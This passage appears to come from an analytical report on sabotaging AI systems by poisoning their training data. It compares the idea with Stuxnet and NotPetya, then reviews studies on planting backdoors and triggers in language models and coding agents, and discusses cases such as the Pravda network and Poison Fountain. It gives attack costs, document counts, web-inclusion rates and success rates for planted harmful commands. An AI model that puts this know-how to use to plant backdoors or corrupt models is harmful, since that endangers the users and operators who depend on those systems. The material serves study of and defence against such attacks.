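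Rendall and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a state enters a confrontation unaware that an opponent has already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Records of how often officials act on AI output without a separate check would show how much protection people provide.

A defender of sabotage could accept all four premises and still reply that bombs also kill people nobody targeted. This is a reasonable reply if the alternative to poisoning an air-defence system is bombing it. But someone planning an air raid can estimate the size of the blast and the number of people living nearby, while a saboteur has no comparable figures for a model that an enemy may use for years.

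### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two older pieces of malicious software offer a partial test of the argument. Neither involved AI, but in both cases a state apparently released software that spread beyond its main targets.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Stuxnet did almost no damage to these machines because it interfered only with particular Siemens industrial controllers connected to a particular arrangement of motors. At Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group,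 estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet therefore supports three of the premises but counts against the second. The attackers reached a guarded plant, the owner kept running the damaged equipment, and the physical harm was considerable. The software spread around the world, but almost all the harm occurred at the intended site. This is a reason to doubt that poisoned data does harm wherever it spreads.

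NotPetya, by contrast, spread far beyond Ukraine. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies doing business in Ukraine used. It copied itself through their networks and made the data on their computers unusable. It crippled Ukrainian banks and ministries, the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and a hospital system in Pennsylvania. It also reached Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, although the American and British governments blame Russian military intelligence for the attack. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars.

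The attackers aimed NotPetya by choosing which accounting program to spread it through, but they lost control of where it went once the first infected computer passed it on. The attackers may not have cared. The case is good evidence that a state will release a badly aimed weapon, but not that better aim was impossible, since Stuxnet had already shown that ordinary software can pick out its target.

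Small Wars Journal (2026) claims that the methods Sandworm used against industrial control systems apply "with equal precision" to AI, including its training data. Sandworm is a Russian military hacking unit that has attacked Ukraine's power supply. Western governments also hold it responsible for NotPetya, malware that spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine, so Sandworm is a poor example of precision. The larger problem is that a learned behaviour does not work like a written instruction.

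Stuxnet's programmers wrote down the exact conditions under which it would do damage, and they could test the code on similar equipment. A saboteur who poisons data cannot write such a condition into the model. What the model acquires is closer to a probability:

P(planted behaviour | input)

The saboteur wants this probability to be near 1 when the trigger is present and near 0 otherwise. Training pushes it towards those values only for the examples in the training data. For every other input, the probability depends on how the model generalises, and the saboteur usually has no copy of the finished model to test. An input that merely resembles the trigger may set off the sabotaged behaviour. Stuxnet shows that saboteurs can confine a written instruction to its target, but that gives little reason to expect that they can confine learned behaviour.

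The comparison with NotPetya fails for different reasons. A poisoned model spreads only when people reuse it, whereas NotPetya copied itself from one computer to the next. Reuse is slower and gives people some opportunity to check the model first. But NotPetya's victims knew almost at once that something was wrong, and Maersk could rebuild its network from clean software. The owner of a poisoned model may notice nothing wrong for years, and by then every saved copy may contain the same flaw.

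## How much data and access an opponent needs

The argument that sabotage cannot be aimed assumes that opponents can reach an AI system's training. They can reach a little of it, since anyone can publish a web page, but experiments are needed to show whether that is enough. Early studies of pretraining assumed that a saboteur would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models the safest because they train on the most data. Later results suggest that some attacks need only a fixed number of documents, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data.

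### The first estimates

Carlini and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that, for 60 dollars, someone could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two popular collections of captioned images in 2022. In the smaller collection, which had about 400 million images, that would have been about 40,000 images. This calculation covered the cost of gaining access to the data and did not show what a model would learn from the poisoned images.

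In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive post-training in language models. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on poisoned text, then gave them ordinary post-training on clean data. They tried to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, favour one product or claim over another, reveal the text of a prompt, or answer harmful requests. With poison at 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack lasted even at 0.001 per cent.

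Even 0.1 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original Apertus model would be 15 billion tokens, about as much text as 100,000 books. If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text, a developer can make sabotage harder just by training on more clean text.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption fails for at least one simple attack. This is the gibberish experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computing. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random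 through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times from different random starting points, which made 72 models.

They judged success by perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. The attack did not work with 100 documents, so the minimum for these models lies between 100 and 250.

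The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following share for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the extra dilution made almost no difference.

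The researchers then trained a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters on a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many poisoned examples in one batch (the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights) made each less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. When they continued training on clean text alone, the success rate slowly fell. The pace depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. The number of examples also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned chat models to answer harmful requests on cue.

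Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without any post-training. For both reasons, the main result looks better for the saboteur than the result of a realistic attack would. An owner would also notice gibberish quickly. An agent that works normally and then does something harmful on cue would be more worrying.

### An agent that runs a harmful command

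A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility from pretraining through to the finished agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They assumed a saboteur who could add documents to the pretraining text but knew nothing about how the developer would train the model and could not interfere with any later stage. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents, which operate a computer by issuing text commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would let the saboteur run any program on the user's machine.

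There were two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the saboteur would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was a kind of text that appears on the target's computers anyway: file paths containing a particular company's name. With poison at 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the fully trained agents gave these results:

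| Model size (parameters) | Success with the ordinary trigger | Success with the rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are easy to misread. The team ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, the score would be

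1 − (1 − p)³²

A score of 92.7 per cent would then correspond to a p of about 8 per cent, or one try in 13, and a score of 10.5 per cent to about one try in 290. Prompts probably differ in how often they set off the command. If some do so nearly every time and others never do, the average rate per try is higher than these figures. Hu and colleagues count this way because a working agent meets its trigger many times and the saboteur may need only one success. This measure suits an intruder trying to get into a company's network, but a saboteur who needs an enemy's air defence to fail on one particular night has far fewer tries.

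In control tests, clean models never issued the command, even with the trigger present. Poisoned models never issued it on a separate set of ordinary tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of responses to trigger-free versions of the test prompts. That rate is per response, so it is not directly comparable with the scores over 32 tries. Poisoned models were also as capable as clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for clean models.

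The results depended heavily on what the poisoned documents contained. The table shows results for the more effective of two document styles. With the other style and the same amount of poison, the largest model scored only 3.2 per cent for the ordinary trigger and zero for the rare one.

The team also reduced the amount of poison, using only the 4-billion model and the rare trigger. In tokens, the highest and lowest amounts were

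0.1% of 100,000,000,000 = 100,000,000

0.0005% of 100,000,000,000 = 500,000

The score was 20.0 per cent with 100 million poisoned tokens, 0.8 per cent with 10 million and 1.4 per cent with 500,000. The smallest amount cannot really have worked better than the middle one, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, since they trained only one model at each of the lower amounts. Chance clearly has a large effect, and a saboteur cannot control it. The model that scored 20.0 per cent was one of three that the team trained in the same way. The three averaged 10.5 per cent, so the other two must have averaged less than 6.

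The lowest amount, 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. In the agent, it produced the harmful command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Much of the difference must come from the post-training that followed and from the harmful command being harder to instil than gibberish. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one easy attack and is not a general estimate of how much data it takes to corrupt a model.

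### From a web page to the training data

Both experiments began with the poison already in the training data. An outsider has to get it there, and most web text is never used to train a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely text that outsiders add to pages they do not own is to end up in training data. Earlier work had focused mainly on well-known sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern training dataset.

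The team examined 181,857 pages from a large public archive of the web, and simulated the additions on copies so as not to harm real sites. It split the chance of success into stages:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

About 3.4 per cent of the pages accepted outside text. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 per cent of the additions. Three successive filters, for general form, language and quality, let through 28.8, 40.4 and 47.1 per cent of what reached them, or about 5.5 per cent overall. Multiplying the stages gives

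0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, a saboteur would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for error, and think automation makes this feasible. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page doesn't accept outside text.

The estimate depends on a single set of filters, and the team could not see the protection against automated posting that many sites have. The simulated additions averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents that produced gibberish in the study behind the figure of 250 averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short additions would have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted opinions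 remained.

The odds look much worse for the attack on the command-line agent. The poisoned documents averaged 200 tokens, so 100 million tokens is about 500,000 documents. At an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, a saboteur would have to try roughly 385 million pages. Even the 2,500 documents that barely worked would take nearly 2 million. A state might manage 2 million pages, but 385 million would be conspicuous. There are cheaper ways into a dataset, as the 60-dollar estimate showed, though a developer can close them once they are public.

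### Does the count matter, or the share?

Suppose 500,000 documents are enough to corrupt an agent trained on 100 billion tokens. If only the number of documents matters, 500,000 would also corrupt a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If their share of the training data matters instead, the saboteur would need 150 times as many, or 75 million.

Souly and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for the count, because they held the number of documents fixed while the clean text grew. Graf and colleagues also trained models, and although they set their poison as a share, one can work out the counts. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing short passages that favoured one company over a competitor. Then they measured how often each model preferred the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size. Each model trained on about 40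 tokens per parameter, so a larger model with a smaller share of poison can have about as many poisoned tokens as a smaller model with a larger share:

| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift after pretraining (percentage points) | Shift after instruction training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
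| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining, models with similar poison counts showed similar shifts, although the poison's share of their training data differed tenfold. This fits the fixed-count rule well, but the rule has limits. After instruction training (supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations), larger models kept much less of the effect. At the highest share of poison, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while models of 709 million parameters and above kept less than 15 per cent.

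The command-line agents showed the opposite pattern. All three sizes of model trained on the same amount of text with the same number of poisoned tokens, but the larger ones were far more likely to issue the harmful command after post-training. The two studies planted different things, which may explain the conflict. A preference between two companies has no trigger and can show up in the kind of conversation that instruction training covers. A backdoor stays dormant throughout clean post-training if the trigger never comes up, so nothing corrects it. If this explanation is right, a saboteur's propaganda would fade in larger models while backdoors would persist. Testing it would require planting both behaviours in the same models and giving them the same post-training. Some of the apparent effect of size in the agent experiment could also come from the ratio of training data to parameters,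 because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25.

A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied overall damage instead of backdoors. They compared poisoned language models with matched clean ones and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, as the share of poison ε increased. The results roughly followed a power law:

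Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Surprisingly, the exponent a was not a whole number. A fully trained model is at a smooth minimum of its loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss very little. If poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the damage should grow with ε², so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage.

Halder and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that limits the influence of these examples gets some protection from poison but loses some of that information. The best balance gives a fractional exponent, a, which depends on q, a number that is lower when extreme examples are more common. If the amount of data grows in step with the size of the model, a = q/(q + 2). If data is abundant relative to the model's size, a = 2 − 2/q. With q = 4, the exponents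 are about 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the poison's share of the data by a factor of 100 would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 20 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. How well dilution works may therefore depend on how much data the model has for its size.

In the team's actual language models, both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A higher *C* means more damage when poisoned data is plentiful, and a higher *a* means the damage falls off faster as poisoned data becomes rarer. Larger models therefore seem more sensitive to heavy poisoning, but they may be less sensitive than small ones when the share of poisoned data is low enough.

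How much data a saboteur needs depends on the goal. General damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, so inflicting it on a model trained on trillions of tokens takes a lot of poisoned data. Making such a model fail in response to a trigger may take only a fixed number of documents. This partly reverses the earlier ranking of military aims, in which making a system perform worse was the easiest. That aim is still the easiest to plan, but for a large model it may require the most poisoned data.

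### Poisoning a model after pretraining

A saboteur with more access can poison a model directly, without having to get anything past a web filter. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Northeastern University, considers a saboteur who fine-tunes an open-weight model on poisoned examples and publishes the result for others to download. The team tested this attack on coding agents of 4 and 9 billion parameters, using about 2,400 correctly solved programming tasks as clean data. The three harms they planted were deleting the user's working files, leaking the user's commands, and letting an outsider connect to the machine.

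Success depended heavily on the amount of poison relative to clean data. The team tested the models on tasks like those in the training data and on five unfamiliar software projects. On the unfamiliar projects, the team tested only one attack with 10 per cent poison or less, and it never worked at those levels. With 25 per cent poison, average success ranged from 32.7 to 63.4 per cent across the three harms and two model sizes, and with 50 per cent it ranged from 84.1 to 94.8 per cent. Model size made no consistent difference. On familiar tasks, success was already at least 85.9 per cent with 25 per cent poison, so a saboteur who tested only on such tasks would badly overestimate how well the attack worked on unfamiliar projects.

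Ten per cent of 2,400 is 240, almost the same as the well-known figure of 250, but it was not enough in this experiment. Because the amount of clean data stayed the same, the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. A complicated action in unfamiliar surroundings may simply take many more examples to teach than gibberish does.

Poisoning made the models worse at benign tasks, which might have warned a user. A short round of further training on benign tasks restored some of the lost performance and left the backdoor intact. The 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was 94.8 per cent before this training and 96.2 per cent after it. The model then scored 35.6 per cent on one test of ordinary ability, compared with 31.0 per cent for the clean original, so users would have had a reason to prefer it. The 9-billion-parameter model recovered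 less, scoring 47.3 per cent on a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 54.3 per cent for the original.

After the saboteur publishes the model, its owner chooses how to run it, and that choice affects how often the attack works. In the coding program whose format the team had used for the poisoned examples, the attack that leaks commands succeeded in 97.0 per cent of trials with the smaller model and 91.0 per cent with the larger. In another popular coding program, it succeeded in 37.3 and 63.0 per cent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article with several of the same contributors, also warns that poisoned datasets and published models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

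Model tampering may require only a tiny change. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers planted a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons in its network. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that the technique does not involve retraining. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents can detect such edits. The saboteur needs the model's weights, so they cannot tamper this way with a model that its developer keeps private unless someone breaks in or has inside help.

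Altering an open-weight model is cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, whom TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned one in July 2026. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that it cost less than 100 dollars and took about an hour. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, a summary of security news, puts the number of training examples at ten. That is far fewer than the hundreds that Syros and colleagues needed, but showing that a backdoor can work is much easier than making it work reliably on unfamiliar projects. The low price is believable with either number of examples, because the original developer has already paid for the expensive part of the training.

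A saboteur who has spent 100 dollars altering a model still has to persuade the opponent to use it, or corrupt a copy that the opponent already trusts. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists many parties in a position to try: the original developer, people who fine-tune, merge or compress models, those who maintain the surrounding software, and the services that distribute the models and software. An owner who downloads a compressed version of a fine-tuned model may be relying on several of them without knowing who they are.

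### What carries over to the largest models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The original Apertus trained on nearly 60 times as much text, of which the 420,000 tokens of gibberish poison would make up about 0.000003 per cent. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant while clean text grew twentyfold, and it may stay constant over another factor of 60. Nobody has published that experiment, which would require deliberately poisoning a very expensive model.

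Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. The trend is steep, but it rests on three sizes, the largest of them small by current standards. Many commercial developers also add a stage that the experiment left out, between pretraining and post-training, which concentrates on high-quality data. Hu and colleagues say that its effect on poison is unknown. Commercial post-training is probably also much longer than the experiment's. More clean training could weaken a backdoor, as it slowly did in the language-switching experiment, or it could leave the backdoor intact because the trigger never appears.

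The planted behaviours were also simpler than many that a military saboteur would want. The command-line agent only had to reproduce a fixed string of text. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned pretraining data can plant an action that adapts to the situation, or a trigger that depends on a combination of circumstances. Making a drone misidentify one army's vehicles in bad weather is a problem of that kind, and it involves images instead of text.

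No experiment has shown that a few hundred documents, planted in a short campaign on the web, can make a frontier agent obey a stranger nine times out of ten. That scenario combines the best results from separate studies. Matsuoka warns against treating such a chain of laboratory results as an observed attack, and against assuming that success rates carry over from one experiment to another. For example, the attack that needed 250 documents produced only gibberish, while the one that reached 92.7 per cent used about 500,000 documents and allowed 32 tries.

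Opponents can therefore tamper with the training of open-weight models that owners download from strangers, and they can plausibly plant simple backdoors in large models trained on the open web. They are least likely to reach the training of a system that an army trains from scratch on its own guarded data, though many armies will not train their own language models that way because of the cost.

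## What has happened outside the laboratory

Experiments show what a saboteur could do to a model. Showing that someone has actually done it takes evidence of intent, of access to the model or its training, and of an effect on the model's behaviour. One early case has good evidence of all three. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and some users set about teaching it to post racist abuse. Hershkovitz includes Tay among four representative cases of data poisoning. There was nothing hidden about the result, however, and Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. The evidence for later cases is patchier:

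| Case | Intent | Access | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | The company alleges it | Strong: the intern worked there | The company reports damage to one research project |
| Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites | Probable, on indirect evidence | Its pages are in a public web archive; their use in training is uncertain | Chatbots cite it, mostly through web search; an effect on weights is unproven |
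| Poison Fountain, an activist project | Its founders declare it | A few documents are in the same archive | Unknown |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face | Strong, but the aim was to break into computers | Strong | Malware ran on users' machines; neither report describes planted model behaviour |

### An insider at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has accused a former intern of sabotaging its model training. According to TechNode (2024), the company says the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with code in an internal research project in June and July 2024 because the student was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. It then sued in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that a claim of that size against an intern is unusual in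 China.

The motive and the tampering are allegations by ByteDance, the plaintiff, and the sum it claims does not measure the damage. ByteDance also says that the interference did not affect its official projects or other business. Outsiders cannot learn much from the claim or the denial, because a company in this position has reason to stress the damage in court and play it down to customers. ByteDance describes disrupted research, which is very different from a backdoor in a finished product.

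There is much less doubt about the access. If the allegations are true, a junior employee with a grievance could interfere with training for weeks at one of China's leading AI developers. A foreign intelligence service would presumably look for someone in that position. Fortune (2024) reported that the company confirmed the dismissal in October, about two months after it happened and after posts about the affair had spread on Chinese social media.

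### The Pravda dispute

The Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, says that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the network's sites in February 2024, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The network seems to make little effort to attract human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

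NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. As evidence of intent, they cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The speech shows that people in Moscow were discussing the idea, but not that whoever runs the network had adopted it.

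Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published the academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, using four separate instances of each in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 per cent), and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

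Which questions produced the citations matters more to the dispute than how many citations there were. Fourteen of the 34 came from questions that NewsGuard had used, and the other 20 came from questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Questions about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so that a chatbot searching the web finds little except propaganda. They doubted that Pravda was exploiting these gaps on purpose, because they expected such a campaign to concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every sort.

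Their explanation fits their evidence better than NewsGuard's does, though 13 questions are a small base for a general conclusion. Neither test reveals much about poisoned training, because the chatbots could search the web, and one that cites a Pravda page has usually found it there. In that case the page is a deceptive input, and blocking the site would end the problem. Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate grooming as causes that operate at the same time, which is possible, but a test for poisoned training would need a model with search turned off.

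Two later studies reached very different figures, mainly because they measured different things. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The researchers had looked for topics with little mainstream coverage, so a high figure was likely. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian.

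Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of those hostile citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they did not become more frequent as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants' search practices were responsible, rather than a coordinated campaign. Their results also fit poorly with the data-void explanation, because the hostile sources turned up most often on well-documented topics. The language of the question may matter more than a shortage of good reporting.

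The best evidence on whether Pravda has reached any model's weights comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. It found 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024. A year later, it found roughly 40,000. Each monthly release of the archive has about 2 billion items, so all 40,000 articles would make up only 0.002 per cent of one release.

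DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which goes further than its tests of a trained model show. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the first sentence of known articles to see whether the model had memorized the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But the model's data ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's output existed, so the test could not detect Pravda. The test also produced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A model may therefore not memorize a site's articles even when the archive holds many of its pages, and a model that can recite an article may not repeat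 its claims when asked about the subject.

DFRLab nevertheless expects the English-language collection to skew models' future answers on matters of interest to Moscow, and expects a stronger effect in languages with less training text. That may happen, particularly with small developers who filter their data lightly. But the 250-document result gives this expectation little support, because making a model produce gibberish on cue is very different from changing the views it expresses. Developers can also act on public warnings. The team behind *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, excluded the Pravda sites from its training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions.

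### Activists who poison what crawlers collect

Poison Fountain, an activist project that appeared around the start of 2026, supplies website owners with faulty text and code for AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to pick up. Its founders regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say openly that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism repeats an anonymous insider's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, they might have better access to AI systems through their jobs than through the web.

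In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far such efforts had got. Three annotators checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand and found at least one fabricated fact, misuse of code or logical error in 68 per cent of them. The Common Crawl archive had stored 14 documents from the project's own feed in the first half of 2026, but had no record of the one independent site the researchers checked that was passing the material on. In FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, the researchers found one page from Nepenthes, a trap that wastes crawlers' time with endless generated text.

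Fourteen documents with assorted errors should have no noticeable effect on a large model. The errors do not teach one consistent response to a trigger, so their effect depends on their share of the training data. The real number of documents could be much higher, because AI companies run their own crawlers and do not publish what those collect. Still, the movement looks smaller than the publicity suggests. Of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues found in Reddit posts, 4.6 per cent involved data poisoning, although they put Nightshade in a separate category. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit forum.

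A more famous success probably came from a web search rather than poisoning. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes how members of another Reddit group posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026, and how the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it for a time. AdNews says the model "absorbed" the story, but the summary picked up a recent post and later stopped repeating it, which makes it more likely that the model just retrieved the post during a search. Reddit took no action against the group, calling it clearly satire.

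The activists want to hurt AI companies, but they can't confine the damage to those companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that large companies filter their data heavily, while systems in hospitals, banks and government offices often depend on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Patients and bank customers could then be the most exposed. It is reasonable to worry that poisoned data might end up in these systems, though TechRadar gives no example of anyone it has harmed.

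### Files on public repositories

Criminals have uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes several that the security company ReversingLabs found. These models gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded them. The Next Web (2026) describes later attacks through Hugging Face and ClawHub, a library of add-ons for AI agents, where an agent may choose and run a harmful add-on without a person clicking anything.

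In these cases the attacker hid ordinary malware in a file or add-on that AI users were likely to trust. The malware did not depend on anything the model had learned. Neither report describes a hostile upload with behaviour planted in the model's weights, which researchers such as Paxton-Fear have produced in demonstrations. Another of Hershkovitz's cases, involving medical data, is also a research study. It showed in 2018 that small changes to the data could mislead a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

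### What armed forces fear

In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, warned that an adversary might poison the Army's training data. "I don't think our data is poisoned now," she said, according to Breaking Defense's *'Poisoned' data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. Swanson worried less about chatbots, which the Army could train on verified data inside a secure network, than about algorithms that inform battlefield decisions. She had asked about a hundred companies how to build and update such systems securely, and hardly any had an answer.

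Hershkovitz, whose memorandum had support from Israel's cyber directorate and its defence research agency, goes further and advises those in charge of military and intelligence systems to assume that some poisoning will occur. The memorandum calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and lists targeting, intelligence assessments and public-health surveillance among the things at risk. None of its four cases involves one state corrupting another's military AI. A memorandum on national security would probably have included such a case if one had been publicly confirmed. Conti's proposal to poison Chinese and Russian systems shows that at least one military lawyer wants such operations, but it isn't evidence that any has taken place.

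### How much the silence proves

The lack of a public military case counts against such sabotage only to the extent that a real case would have come to light. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability p that some kind of sabotage has happened, and thinks that if it had, the public would have heard of it with probability r. After hearing nothing, the analyst should lower the probability to

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

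If p is 30 per cent and r is 90 per cent, silence lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. If r is 10 per cent, it falls only to about 28 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the effect of silence depends on r.

For a military system, r is probably low. The owner first has to notice something wrong, and a backdoor may do nothing until its trigger appears in a war. Then the owner has to recognise sabotage, when bad data, a programming mistake or enemy jamming could explain the same failure. An army that does recognise it has good reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement would reveal a weakness and might show the saboteur what the army's investigators can detect. The saboteur will not announce it either. Stuxnet became public because copies spread to computers where independent security researchers could examine them, but outside researchers will seldom get to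 examine the model in a missile.

Sabotage through the open web is easier to discover. DFRLab and Zhang and colleagues could count suspicious pages in a public archive without any developer's help, so a very large campaign would probably attract attention. The same searches would find nothing if an intelligence service had recruited one engineer or added a few hundred unremarkable documents that no one knew to look for.

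## Why a corrupted model may do more than the saboteur intended

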